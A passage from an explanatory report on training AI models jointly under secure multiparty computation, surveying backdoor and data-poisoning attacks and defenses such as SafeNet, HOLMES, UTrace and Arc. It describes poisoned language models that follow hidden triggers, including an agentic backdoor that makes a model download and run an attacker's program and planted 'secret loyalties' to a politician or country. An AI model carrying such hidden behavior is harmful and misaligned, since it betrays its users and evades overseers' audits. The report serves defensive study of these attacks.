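The parties can also take their seed from a public source. The US standards agency NIST runs a randomness beacon, which publishes random numbers at regular intervals. Two companies could agree on Monday to use the number the beacon will publish at noon on Friday, and neither could then change the seed by quitting. They would have to trust NIST, which a Chinese partner in a joint laboratory would be unlikely to do. Combining an American beacon with a Chinese one would bring back the original problem, because the operator that published last could withhold its number. *Cryptocurrency Smart Contracts for Distributed Consensus of Public Randomness* explains that NIST's newer format includes commitments for combining beacons, but that the format relies on an operator's reputation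 to discourage it from withholding numbers.

The same paper describes two other ways to deal with quitting. Each party can put down a deposit, which it loses if it refuses to reveal its number. This works only if the deposit is worth more than the chance to pick a better seed, and a government might not care about the money. Or each party can lock its number in a puzzle that takes at least an hour to solve. If the others reveal within five minutes, a party that stays silent must do so before it could have solved their puzzles, and they can recover its number an hour later by solving its puzzle.

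A party that withholds its number may still learn the result early, though it cannot change it. *RANDGENER* (2023) points out that in some protocols of this kind, that party can compute the result at once, while the others have to wait for the puzzle to be solved. In *Commit-Reveal²*, Lee and Gee (2025) draw the order of revealing at random, so that a cheater cannot count on revealing last.

The parties also have to fix the program and the data before they learn the seed. If they took the seed from the digits of π, for instance, nobody could alter it, but everyone would know it in advance, and a party could design its part of the program or choose its training examples to suit it. To prevent this, the parties can exchange fingerprints of the program and the datasets before drawing the seed.

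### A program that everyone can read

The agreed program includes the network's architecture, the training code, the rule for ordering the data, and settings such as the step size (hyperparameters). It also includes the compiler, which translates the code into instructions for the machines. Every party can read all of this, but one party may have designed most of it.

Researchers have published backdoors that use several of these parts. An architectural backdoor adds a path through the network that reacts to a particular pattern in the input. The reaction comes from the wiring rather than from learned weights, so it can survive retraining from scratch on clean data. A data-ordering attack leaves every example unchanged but arranges the examples so that each batch's gradient resembles one from poisoned data. A compiler backdoor inserts the trigger check during compilation, so neither the source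 code nor the weights show any sign of it. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) mentions attacks that add a malicious objective to the loss.

Joint coin tossing stops the data-ordering attack if the parties draw the seed after fixing their datasets and the seed determines the order. Each party can check for a compiler backdoor by compiling the program with its own tools and comparing the results with the others'. This check fails if all the tools share the same flaw, and it is harder under MPC because there are few MPC compilers. The parties can make an architectural backdoor stand out by starting from a published design and requiring a reason for every departure from it.

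A dishonest designer has less room to manipulate hyperparameters, because there are few of them and most values are unremarkable. But the designer could privately train small models with 1,000 combinations of settings and propose the combination that suited it best, which would look ordinary. As with restarts, this can select only traits that already appear in roughly one model in a thousand, and a trait found in small models may not carry over to a large one.

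These precautions work best when all parties understand the program equally well. Goldwasser and colleagues acknowledge that verifying a computation helps only when the outside trainer supplies nothing but computing power. They call the case where it also supplies expertise considerably harder and leave it for future work. In a joint project, one party may be years ahead in some part of the design. If it proposes an unusual component, its partner may not be able to tell whether the component improves the design or hides a backdoor. Refusing everything unfamiliar would mean losing much of what the stronger party could contribute.

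A published design can hide a backdoor. In 2006, NIST standardized a random number generator called Dual EC, which the US National Security Agency had promoted. Its public specification included two constants that it did not explain. In 2007, two researchers showed that whoever chose the constants could have kept a secret that let them predict the generator's output. NIST withdrew the generator only in 2014, after documents leaked by Edward Snowden renewed suspicion. A training program could contain similar unexplained constants, including in the generator that expands the seed.

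### Starting weights as part of the program

A pretrained model is usually the largest set of unexplained constants in a training program. If the parties fine-tune one, its weights are part of the program. Publishing those billions of numbers does not let anyone understand them, and the party that supplied them could have edited them before the joint run.

Choudhary and colleagues use this method to plant backdoors in already trained image classifiers. They add a faint signal to a few columns of the weights in the last layers and cover it with random noise. Distinguishing the result from a clean model with the same kind of noise is at least as hard as sparse principal component analysis. On small photographs from CIFAR-10, the trigger worked 93.5 to 99.6 percent of the time. Accuracy fell by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and the larger drops might arouse suspicion. Fine-tuning only sometimes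 weakened the backdoor.

Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, object that this proof compares the backdoored model with a noisy copy, not with the original, so the noise may reveal the tampering. Their method finds a direction inside the trained network that already separates two classes, such as two kinds of animal, and strengthens it so that a suitable trigger pushes an image from one class into the other. They changed only the final layer, and none of the five defenses they tried stopped the attack without making the model useless. But they only conjecture that their backdoor is undetectable, and both papers deal with image classifiers.

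An undetectable backdoor for language models exists in theory, but it relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, which makes a program unreadable without changing what it computes and is far too slow for practical use. Bogdanov and colleagues also point out that even the honest models in that construction have to contain obfuscated circuits, so partners could refuse any program that contains them. Refusing a pretrained model is harder, because the partners would then have to do all of the pretraining under MPC.

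### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Partners who cannot detect a backdoor may still be able to remove it. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs without anyone having to see them.

They start from an old method for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo 100 but gives wrong answers for 15 percent of inputs, scattered at random, and 7 + 6 may be one of them. The user picks a random number, say 58, and has the program compute 7 + 58, which is 65, and 6 − 58, which is 48 modulo 100. The user then has it compute 65 + 48 and gets 13, without the program ever adding 7 and 6 directly. Each of the three computations has a 15 percent chance of hitting an error, so the final answer is wrong at most 45 percent of the time. Repeating the procedure with new random numbers and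 taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely.

The same idea works for a model whose correct answers lie close to a linear function of the input. To get a trustworthy answer for an input x, the user picks two random points on a straight line through x, runs the model on both, and extends the line between the two answers back to x. Suppose the correct answer at x is 2, but a backdoor makes the model answer 100. If the model gives 14 at a distance of 4 and 20 at a distance of 6, the answer rises by 3 per unit of distance, so at x it should be 14 − 4 × 3 = 2. The user repeats this with other lines and takes the median of the results. The user chooses the points so that each one on its own looks like an ordinary random input, so an attacker who has corrupted only a few inputs is unlikely to have corrupted these.

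Extending the line magnifies errors. For inputs with n numbers, the basic method guarantees an answer within δ of the truth only if the model is usually within δ/(20n) of it. If the noise in the correct answers is harmless, an improved version magnifies errors by about n⁰·⁹ instead of n. Another version handles polynomials, but the computation it needs rises steeply with the degree.

Another method produces an entire clean model for yes-or-no functions that a few simple patterns dominate, such as shallow decision trees. It finds these patterns by querying the suspect model, then uses fresh data to estimate how much each one contributes. The result depends on the true patterns and the fresh data, so it is practically the same whether or not the suspect model had a backdoor.

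All these methods only ask the model questions, so partners could in principle use them on a model that stays in shares, although they would have to pay for every question under MPC. The guarantees hold under three conditions:

- The suspect model must be accurate on ordinary inputs, which the user can check with a modest number of fresh examples.
- The correct answers must lie close to a function of one of the types described above.
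- The attacker must not control the distribution of inputs and correct answers.

As far as anyone knows, a language model fails the second condition, because the right continuation of a text is not close to a linear function, a low-degree polynomial or a shallow decision tree. The third condition is doubtful in a joint project, where the parties supply the data and may have no independent source of correct answers. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that such methods could one day work on real models.

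A more general defense, from the 2022 paper on undetectable backdoors, adds random noise to each input several times and averages the model's answers. It requires few assumptions about the model, but it works only if the noise is larger than the change that triggers the backdoor. An attacker who knows how much noise the partners will add can make the backdoor require a larger change. The 2024 paper points out that the attacker can also corrupt the model's answers for all inputs near a chosen one, so that averaging them still gives the wrong answer.

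## Poisoned data and hidden models inside a correct protocol

Cryptography can do least to enforce the assumption that nobody has contributed poisoned examples. A secure protocol only has to match what a trusted party would do, and the trusted party accepts any dataset. If B has a million genuine documents and submits a different million, which cryptographers call input substitution, it breaks no rule, because the definition of security doesn't refer to a party's true data.

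The definition's one restriction on B is that, in the ideal world, B must choose its dataset without seeing A's. A real protocol must therefore not let B copy A's encrypted data and submit the copy as its own. Helen prevents such copying by requiring each party to prove in zero knowledge that it knows the numbers inside its encrypted submission. Zheng and colleagues note that Helen does not protect against poisoning and that MPC protocols generally cannot ensure that a party provides true data.

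Secrecy also keeps the other parties from searching the data for poison, because the shares of a poisoned example look like any others.

### One dishonest contributor in twenty

Chaudhari and colleagues measured how much damage a single contributor can do. They used four MPC protocols, two honest-but-curious and two malicious-secure, with two to four servers. They trained logistic regression models and small neural networks on five datasets, which contained handwritten digits, handwritten characters, pictures of clothing, small photographs and census records.

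In one experiment, 20 contributors supplied pictures of the digits 1 and 7. One of them added 100 pictures of a 1 with a white pixel in the top left corner, labeled as 7s. The model classified all 100 marked 1s in the test as 7s, while its accuracy on ordinary pictures stayed at about 99 percent. The results were similar under all four protocols. Malicious security made no difference because the servers computed everything correctly.

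In a targeted attack, which needs no trigger, the attacker picks particular test examples and contributes data that makes the model get them wrong. With one dishonest contributor out of 20, this worked on more than 83 percent of the chosen examples. Chaudhari and colleagues write that accuracy measurements cannot reveal such attacks. However, unlike the backdoor, the targeted attacks on the digits lowered accuracy by about 5 to 10 percent, which a careful partner might notice.

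An attacker needs a much smaller share of the data to poison a language model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), the source of the 250-document experiment mentioned earlier, Souly, Rando and colleagues trained models to produce gibberish after a trigger. The attack failed with 100 malicious documents but worked on every model with 250, although the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training text.

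Producing gibberish is a simple behavior, and attackers may need more poisoned data to teach a model more useful ones. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to make a computer-operating model issue a command to download and run an attacker's program whenever it met a file path containing a certain company's name. They poisoned 0.1 percent of a 100-billion-token corpus with documents that presented this as a fact, in the style of manuals and forum answers. They then put the model through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on clean data. The largest version, with 4 billion weights, still issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7 percent of the requests containing the trigger.

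With a rare string of symbols as the trigger, the rate was only 10.5 percent, and in a single run with 2,500 poisoned documents it was 1.4 percent. Planting a secret loyalty might therefore take far more than 250 documents, but a rival that supplies half of a large corpus could include that many. Even 0.1 percent of Hu and colleagues' corpus was 100 million tokens.

### Voting instead of training together

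Chaudhari and colleagues' defense, SafeNet, limits each contributor to one vote. Each contributor trains a model on its own data in the ordinary way, holding back a tenth of the data for testing. It then splits the model and the test data into shares for the servers. Under MPC, the servers test every model on everyone's test data and exclude the models with low accuracy. To classify a new input, they run the remaining models on shares and take the most common answer.

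A dishonest contributor can submit any model it likes, including one with an undetectable backdoor, but it still controls only one vote. Suppose t of m contributors are dishonest and always vote for the wrong answer, while each honest model is wrong with probability at most p. On average, the honest models cast at least (m − t)(1 − p) correct votes. This is at least half of the total if

t ≤ m(1 − 2p) / (2(1 − p)).

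With 20 contributors and honest models that err 5 percent of the time, the vote tolerates nine dishonest contributors. If the honest models err 40 percent of the time, it tolerates only three. Chaudhari and colleagues prove that the vote is correct with high probability within these limits, provided that the honest models err independently. Models trained on similar data often fail on the same hard examples, so this assumption may not hold.

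The margin of a vote also shows how far a user can trust an individual answer. If 14 models choose one answer and six choose another, changing three votes would leave the result at 11 to 9, so three dishonest contributors could not have decided the answer.

The backdoor never worked on the digits when up to nine of the 20 contributors supplied poisoned data. The next table shows a harder test with clothing pictures, a neural network with three hidden layers, and ten contributors, one of them dishonest. Both methods used a malicious-secure protocol with four servers. The joint model's training time and traffic are for ten passes through the data.

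| | One model trained under MPC | SafeNet |
|---|---|---|
| Training time under MPC | 3.9 hours | 6 minutes |
| Data sent during training | 2.8 TB | 76 GB |
| Accuracy with a backdoor attack | 84.1% | 84.4% |
| Backdoor success | 100% | 0% |
| Targeted attack on uncertain examples | 100% | 32% |
| Time per prediction | 3.5 ms | 26 ms |

SafeNet was 39 times faster and sent about 36 times less data because training happened outside MPC. Predictions are slower because the servers run ten models. If the contributors start from the same public model and retrain only its last layer, the servers can run the common layers once, which reduces the slowdown from about eightfold to 1.6-fold. But a backdoor in the public model would then be in every contributor's model.

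SafeNet produces a committee of models, each trained on one contributor's data. On the small photographs, the committee reached 62.8 percent accuracy, compared with 65 percent for a model fine-tuned on all the data. The guarantee was also weaker on this harder task. With one dishonest contributor out of ten, the committee was guaranteed to classify only 51.9 percent of the pictures correctly, and with two, 39.8 percent.

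A committee of separately trained models is a poor substitute for a joint language model. Each contributor would have to pay for its own full training run, and no model could combine what is learned from A's data with what is learned from B's. Voting cannot work between two rivals, because a dishonest party's model and an honest party's model tie when they disagree.

### Fixing and testing the data before training

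The parties can at least require each contributor to fix its dataset in advance by publishing a commitment to it, such as a cryptographic fingerprint. The protocol then checks under MPC that the shares it uses match the commitment. In Helen, this prevents a party from using different data at different stages of training. The committed data may still be poisoned, but the commitment preserves evidence of which data each party used.

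Cerebro, an earlier system for training under MPC, uses this evidence in audits. According to *A Survey On Secure Machine Learning* (2025), any party can demand an audit if the model behaves strangely or does worse than one trained on that party's data alone. All the parties then resubmit their datasets for comparison with the commitments. The survey points out that a party can claim to have lost its data, which can't be recovered from the fingerprint. The computing parties could close this gap by keeping their shares of the training data. With a 3-of-5 threshold, any three of them could reconstruct a dataset without its owner's help. But with two parties and additive shares, the accused party could claim to have lost its shares too.

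The parties can also test the data before they train on it. *HOLMES* (Chang, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2023) lets them check the range, average, variance or distribution of values in each dataset without seeing the records. Each party loads its data before it learns which tests the others have chosen, so it cannot adjust the data to pass. If it quits and asks to start again, it has to use the same data.

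HOLMES is efficient because most of a test concerns only one party's data. That party computes the statistic and proves to each of the others in zero knowledge that it is correct. The parties need MPC only for the last step, when a test combines statistics from several datasets. This made simple tests more than ten times as fast as the alternatives Chang and colleagues tried.

Tests on combinations of attributes are harder. If five attributes, such as age and income, each have ten possible values, there are 100,000 combinations to count. To hide which combination a record belongs to, a program would have to update all 100,000 counters for every record. HOLMES instead keeps a few random sums of the counters, which are enough to estimate how far the data is from the expected distribution. This was up to 10,000 times faster.

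Every test reveals one bit, whether the data passed. One test leaks little, but a party that could choose many tests might learn something sensitive.

Statistical tests are useful against skewed or careless data but are unlikely to reveal a backdoor. Souly and colleagues' 250 documents would hardly change any overall statistic of a 260-billion-token corpus. The parties would need to examine the documents individually, for instance by using a language model to look for suspicious text. At VeilTune's speed of about 1.4 seconds for a short review, one pair of machines would need more than four years to check 100 million documents under MPC.

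Another approach is to change the training. Hayes and Ohrimenko, in *Contamination Attacks and Mitigation in Multi-Party Machine Learning*, use adversarial training to keep the joint model from learning patterns specific to one party's data. This defends against contaminated data and hides whether a party took part. But parties usually pool their data because each has something the others lack, and the same training could keep the model from learning it.

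### Opening all the data

The parties could also reveal their data to each other and keep only the weights secret-shared. Each party could then search the other's examples with its own tools at ordinary speed. This would expose crude poison, such as examples that contain the phrase "Quartz ledger:", but an attacker can hide poison in examples that look harmless.

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) gave a language model ordinary requests, asked for brief answers, and added a hidden instruction to love a target such as Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom. They deleted every answer that referred to the target or that an AI judge found favorable to it. In one surviving example, the model was asked to explain what an API is and answered, "A software intermediary."

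Other models that trained on the surviving answers still picked up the preference. When asked about their favorites, three models trained on the Reagan data named Reagan 6, 74 and 96 percent of the time, and none named him after training on clean data. Draganov and colleagues tried 11 ways to clean the data, and none stopped the attack consistently. In one test they told an AI filter exactly how the attack worked and what its target was, and in another they had a different model rewrite every answer.

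A small contributor probably could not use this attack. In most of the experiments, all the examples were poisoned, and the effect depended on the poisoned share of the data. Poisoning 2,000 of 5,000 examples worked about as well as poisoning 4,000 of 10,000. But two rivals who each supply half of the fine-tuning data would both have a large share. They could reduce the danger by agreeing on who may write the examples, because reading them is not enough.

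### Tracing a fault to its contributor

If poisoned data gets through, the parties may still be able to find out who supplied it. *UTrace* (Rose, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) tries to trace a wrong answer reported by a user to the contributor whose data caused it, without revealing anyone's data.

At several points during training, the parties calculate a gradient for each training example and store a compressed version in shares. To reduce computation, they use only the last layer or two of the network. After a user reports a wrong answer, the parties calculate the gradient that would make the model more likely to give that answer. They then compare its direction with that of each stored gradient, scoring the match from −1 to 1. A high score means that training on the example pushed the model toward the mistake.

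UTrace averages only each contributor's highest scores, because averaging all of them would hide a small number of poisoned examples. Suppose a dishonest contributor has ten poisoned examples that score 0.9 and 990 clean ones that score 0. Its overall average is 0.009, so an honest contributor whose examples all score 0.01 would look more suspicious. Averaging only the top ten scores gives 0.9 for the dishonest contributor and 0.01 for the honest one. Rose and colleagues found that using the top 32 worked well against several attacks.

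The tests of UTrace used small photographs from ten contributors, up to four of them dishonest. The table shows the share of dishonest contributors that UTrace identified while wrongly flagging at most 0.1 percent of honest ones.

| Attack | One dishonest contributor | Four dishonest contributors |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger with false labels | 99.8% | 95.5% |
| False labels for one group of similar pictures | 72.2% | 24.0% |
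| Slightly altered pictures with correct labels, aimed at chosen pictures | 50.0% | 0% |
| Slightly altered pictures with correct labels and a trigger | 35.3% | 0.2% |

Subtle poison thus usually escaped a formal accusation, although UTrace often still ranked a dishonest contributor first. In the third attack it always did.

An earlier method, Camel, approximately removes each contributor's influence from the model and checks whether the mistake disappears. This works well against a single culprit. But if two contributors plant the same backdoor, removing either one's influence leaves the other's in place, so neither looks responsible. UTrace avoids this weakness because an example's score does not depend on whether someone else supplied a copy.

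Preparing the saved gradients takes the most time. For an image classifier far smaller than a language model, it took 374 hours on a local network with an honest-but-curious protocol and 1,372 hours with a malicious-secure one. Each trace then took less than a minute with the first protocol and about three and a half minutes with the second. Over a simulated long-distance connection, a trace took nearly two hours with the first and more than six with the second.

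Tracing requires someone to notice a failure first. A user can report a wrong image label, but a model with a secret loyalty may give advice that merely seems bad, or act only when nobody can correct it. UTrace also assumes that whoever reports the failure is honest, since a false report could incriminate an innocent contributor. It assumes that most contributors are honest too, but with only two contributors, there is no honest majority to compare a suspect with.

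Even after identifying the culprit, the parties would have to remove the backdoor by repairing the model or training it again without the poisoned data.

### Inspecting a model that nobody can read

Keeping the finished model in shares prevents any one party from copying it, but also from examining it. To examine it, the parties can query the model under MPC, run inspection tools on the shares, or reveal the weights to an auditor.

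| Method | Cost | What it can find | Who gains a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions under MPC | One secure prediction per question, or many for a long answer | Behavior that the questions happen to trigger | Nobody directly, though someone who sees many answers could train an imitation |
| Inspection tools on shares | From little more than one prediction to hundreds of hours of preparation | Signs that the agreed tools can measure | Nobody, if the results reveal little about the weights |
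| Weights opened to an auditor | Ordinary computing | Anything that current tools can find, including through open-ended exploration | The auditor, and anyone who steals the weights from it |

The simplest way to check a hidden model is to question it. In *PrivFair* (2022), one party supplies a model and another supplies test data, and a protocol measures how fairly the model treats different groups without revealing either input. Rivals could test for backdoors in the same way, each keeping its questions secret from the other. At VeilTune's speed, 10,000 short questions with one-word answers would take about four hours and 6 terabytes of data. A large model would take far longer, especially if it had to write long answers.

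Testers who question a model rarely find a behavior whose trigger they do not know. Lamerton and Roger's auditors did not find the model's secret loyalty until they knew which politician it favored. Hu and colleagues' poisoned models scored about the same as clean ones on standard tests, averaging 58.5 and 58.3 percent respectively at the largest size. In Draganov and colleagues' experiments, audits of the finished models sometimes detected the attack, but did so less well when the planted preference appeared only after a password.

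Inspection tools can use the model's weights and activations as well as its answers. One common tool, a probe, multiplies a layer's activations by a list of numbers to test whether the model is representing something, such as a falsehood. Under MPC, this would add little work to a prediction. Tools that need gradients require more work. On a local network, one UTrace trace took about as long as 50 to 100 predictions, not counting the preparation.

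Inspection under MPC has a further difficulty that faster hardware would not solve. Researchers studying a network usually use what they see in one layer to decide where to look next, but under MPC they would see only what the parties had agreed to reveal. If the parties opened activations whenever an investigator asked, they could give away enough to copy the model. If they opened only a final score, the investigator could miss anything the score did not measure.

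Lycklama, Viand and colleagues (2024) accept this restriction in *Holding Secrets Accountable*. Their system, Arc, runs audits under MPC but permits only functions on an agreed list. The parties have to choose these functions carefully, because an audit's result can itself leak private information. Arc's audits also have identifiable abort, so a party cannot anonymously block an audit to hide something.

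Opening the weights to an auditor avoids the extra computation and lets the auditor explore the model freely. But the parties would have to trust the auditor not to keep the model, sell it or let it be stolen. In a joint American and Chinese project, the two sides would have as much trouble agreeing on an auditor as on a third computing party. If each country sent its own inspectors, both could end up with a copy.

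Lycklama and colleagues note that a party could give even a trustworthy auditor different data or weights from those it used. In their system, Arc, the parties commit to the datasets, the random numbers and the finished model, and sign the commitments together. An auditor can later check everything it receives against these commitments. The researchers' method of checking was up to 10,000 times faster than the alternatives they tested.

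How much secrecy the finished model needs depends on how the parties have agreed to use it. Goldstein and Salib's laboratory would give each government a version of the model anyway, so the parties could open the weights after training and each inspect them with its own tools. A model that neither party may use alone must stay split into secret shares, so its owners must choose between letting an auditor see the weights, who could then copy them, and relying on tests that can find less.

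### A training record and a clean model

Arc's signed commitments amount to a training record. If T is the agreed training program, D₁ to Dₘ are the datasets and J is the list of random numbers, the record shows that

M = T(D₁, …, Dₘ, J).

This statement concerns a single calculation, and the parties can verify it without understanding the model. A record for a model trained on "Quartz ledger:" examples would pass every check.

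A model has no unwanted behavior only if it behaves acceptably on every input it could receive. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible prompts of 20 tokens, so nobody can try them all. The parties would also need to define unwanted behavior precisely enough to test for it. They may not agree on a definition, since A may welcome answers in its favor that B considers a defect.

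If the model misbehaves, the record still narrows the search for the cause. As long as corruption stayed below the threshold, the parties know that nobody altered the weights during training, so they can concentrate on the program and the datasets, whose contents are fixed. The record also lets them repeat an inspection years later with better tools, if someone has kept the data or enough parties have kept their shares.
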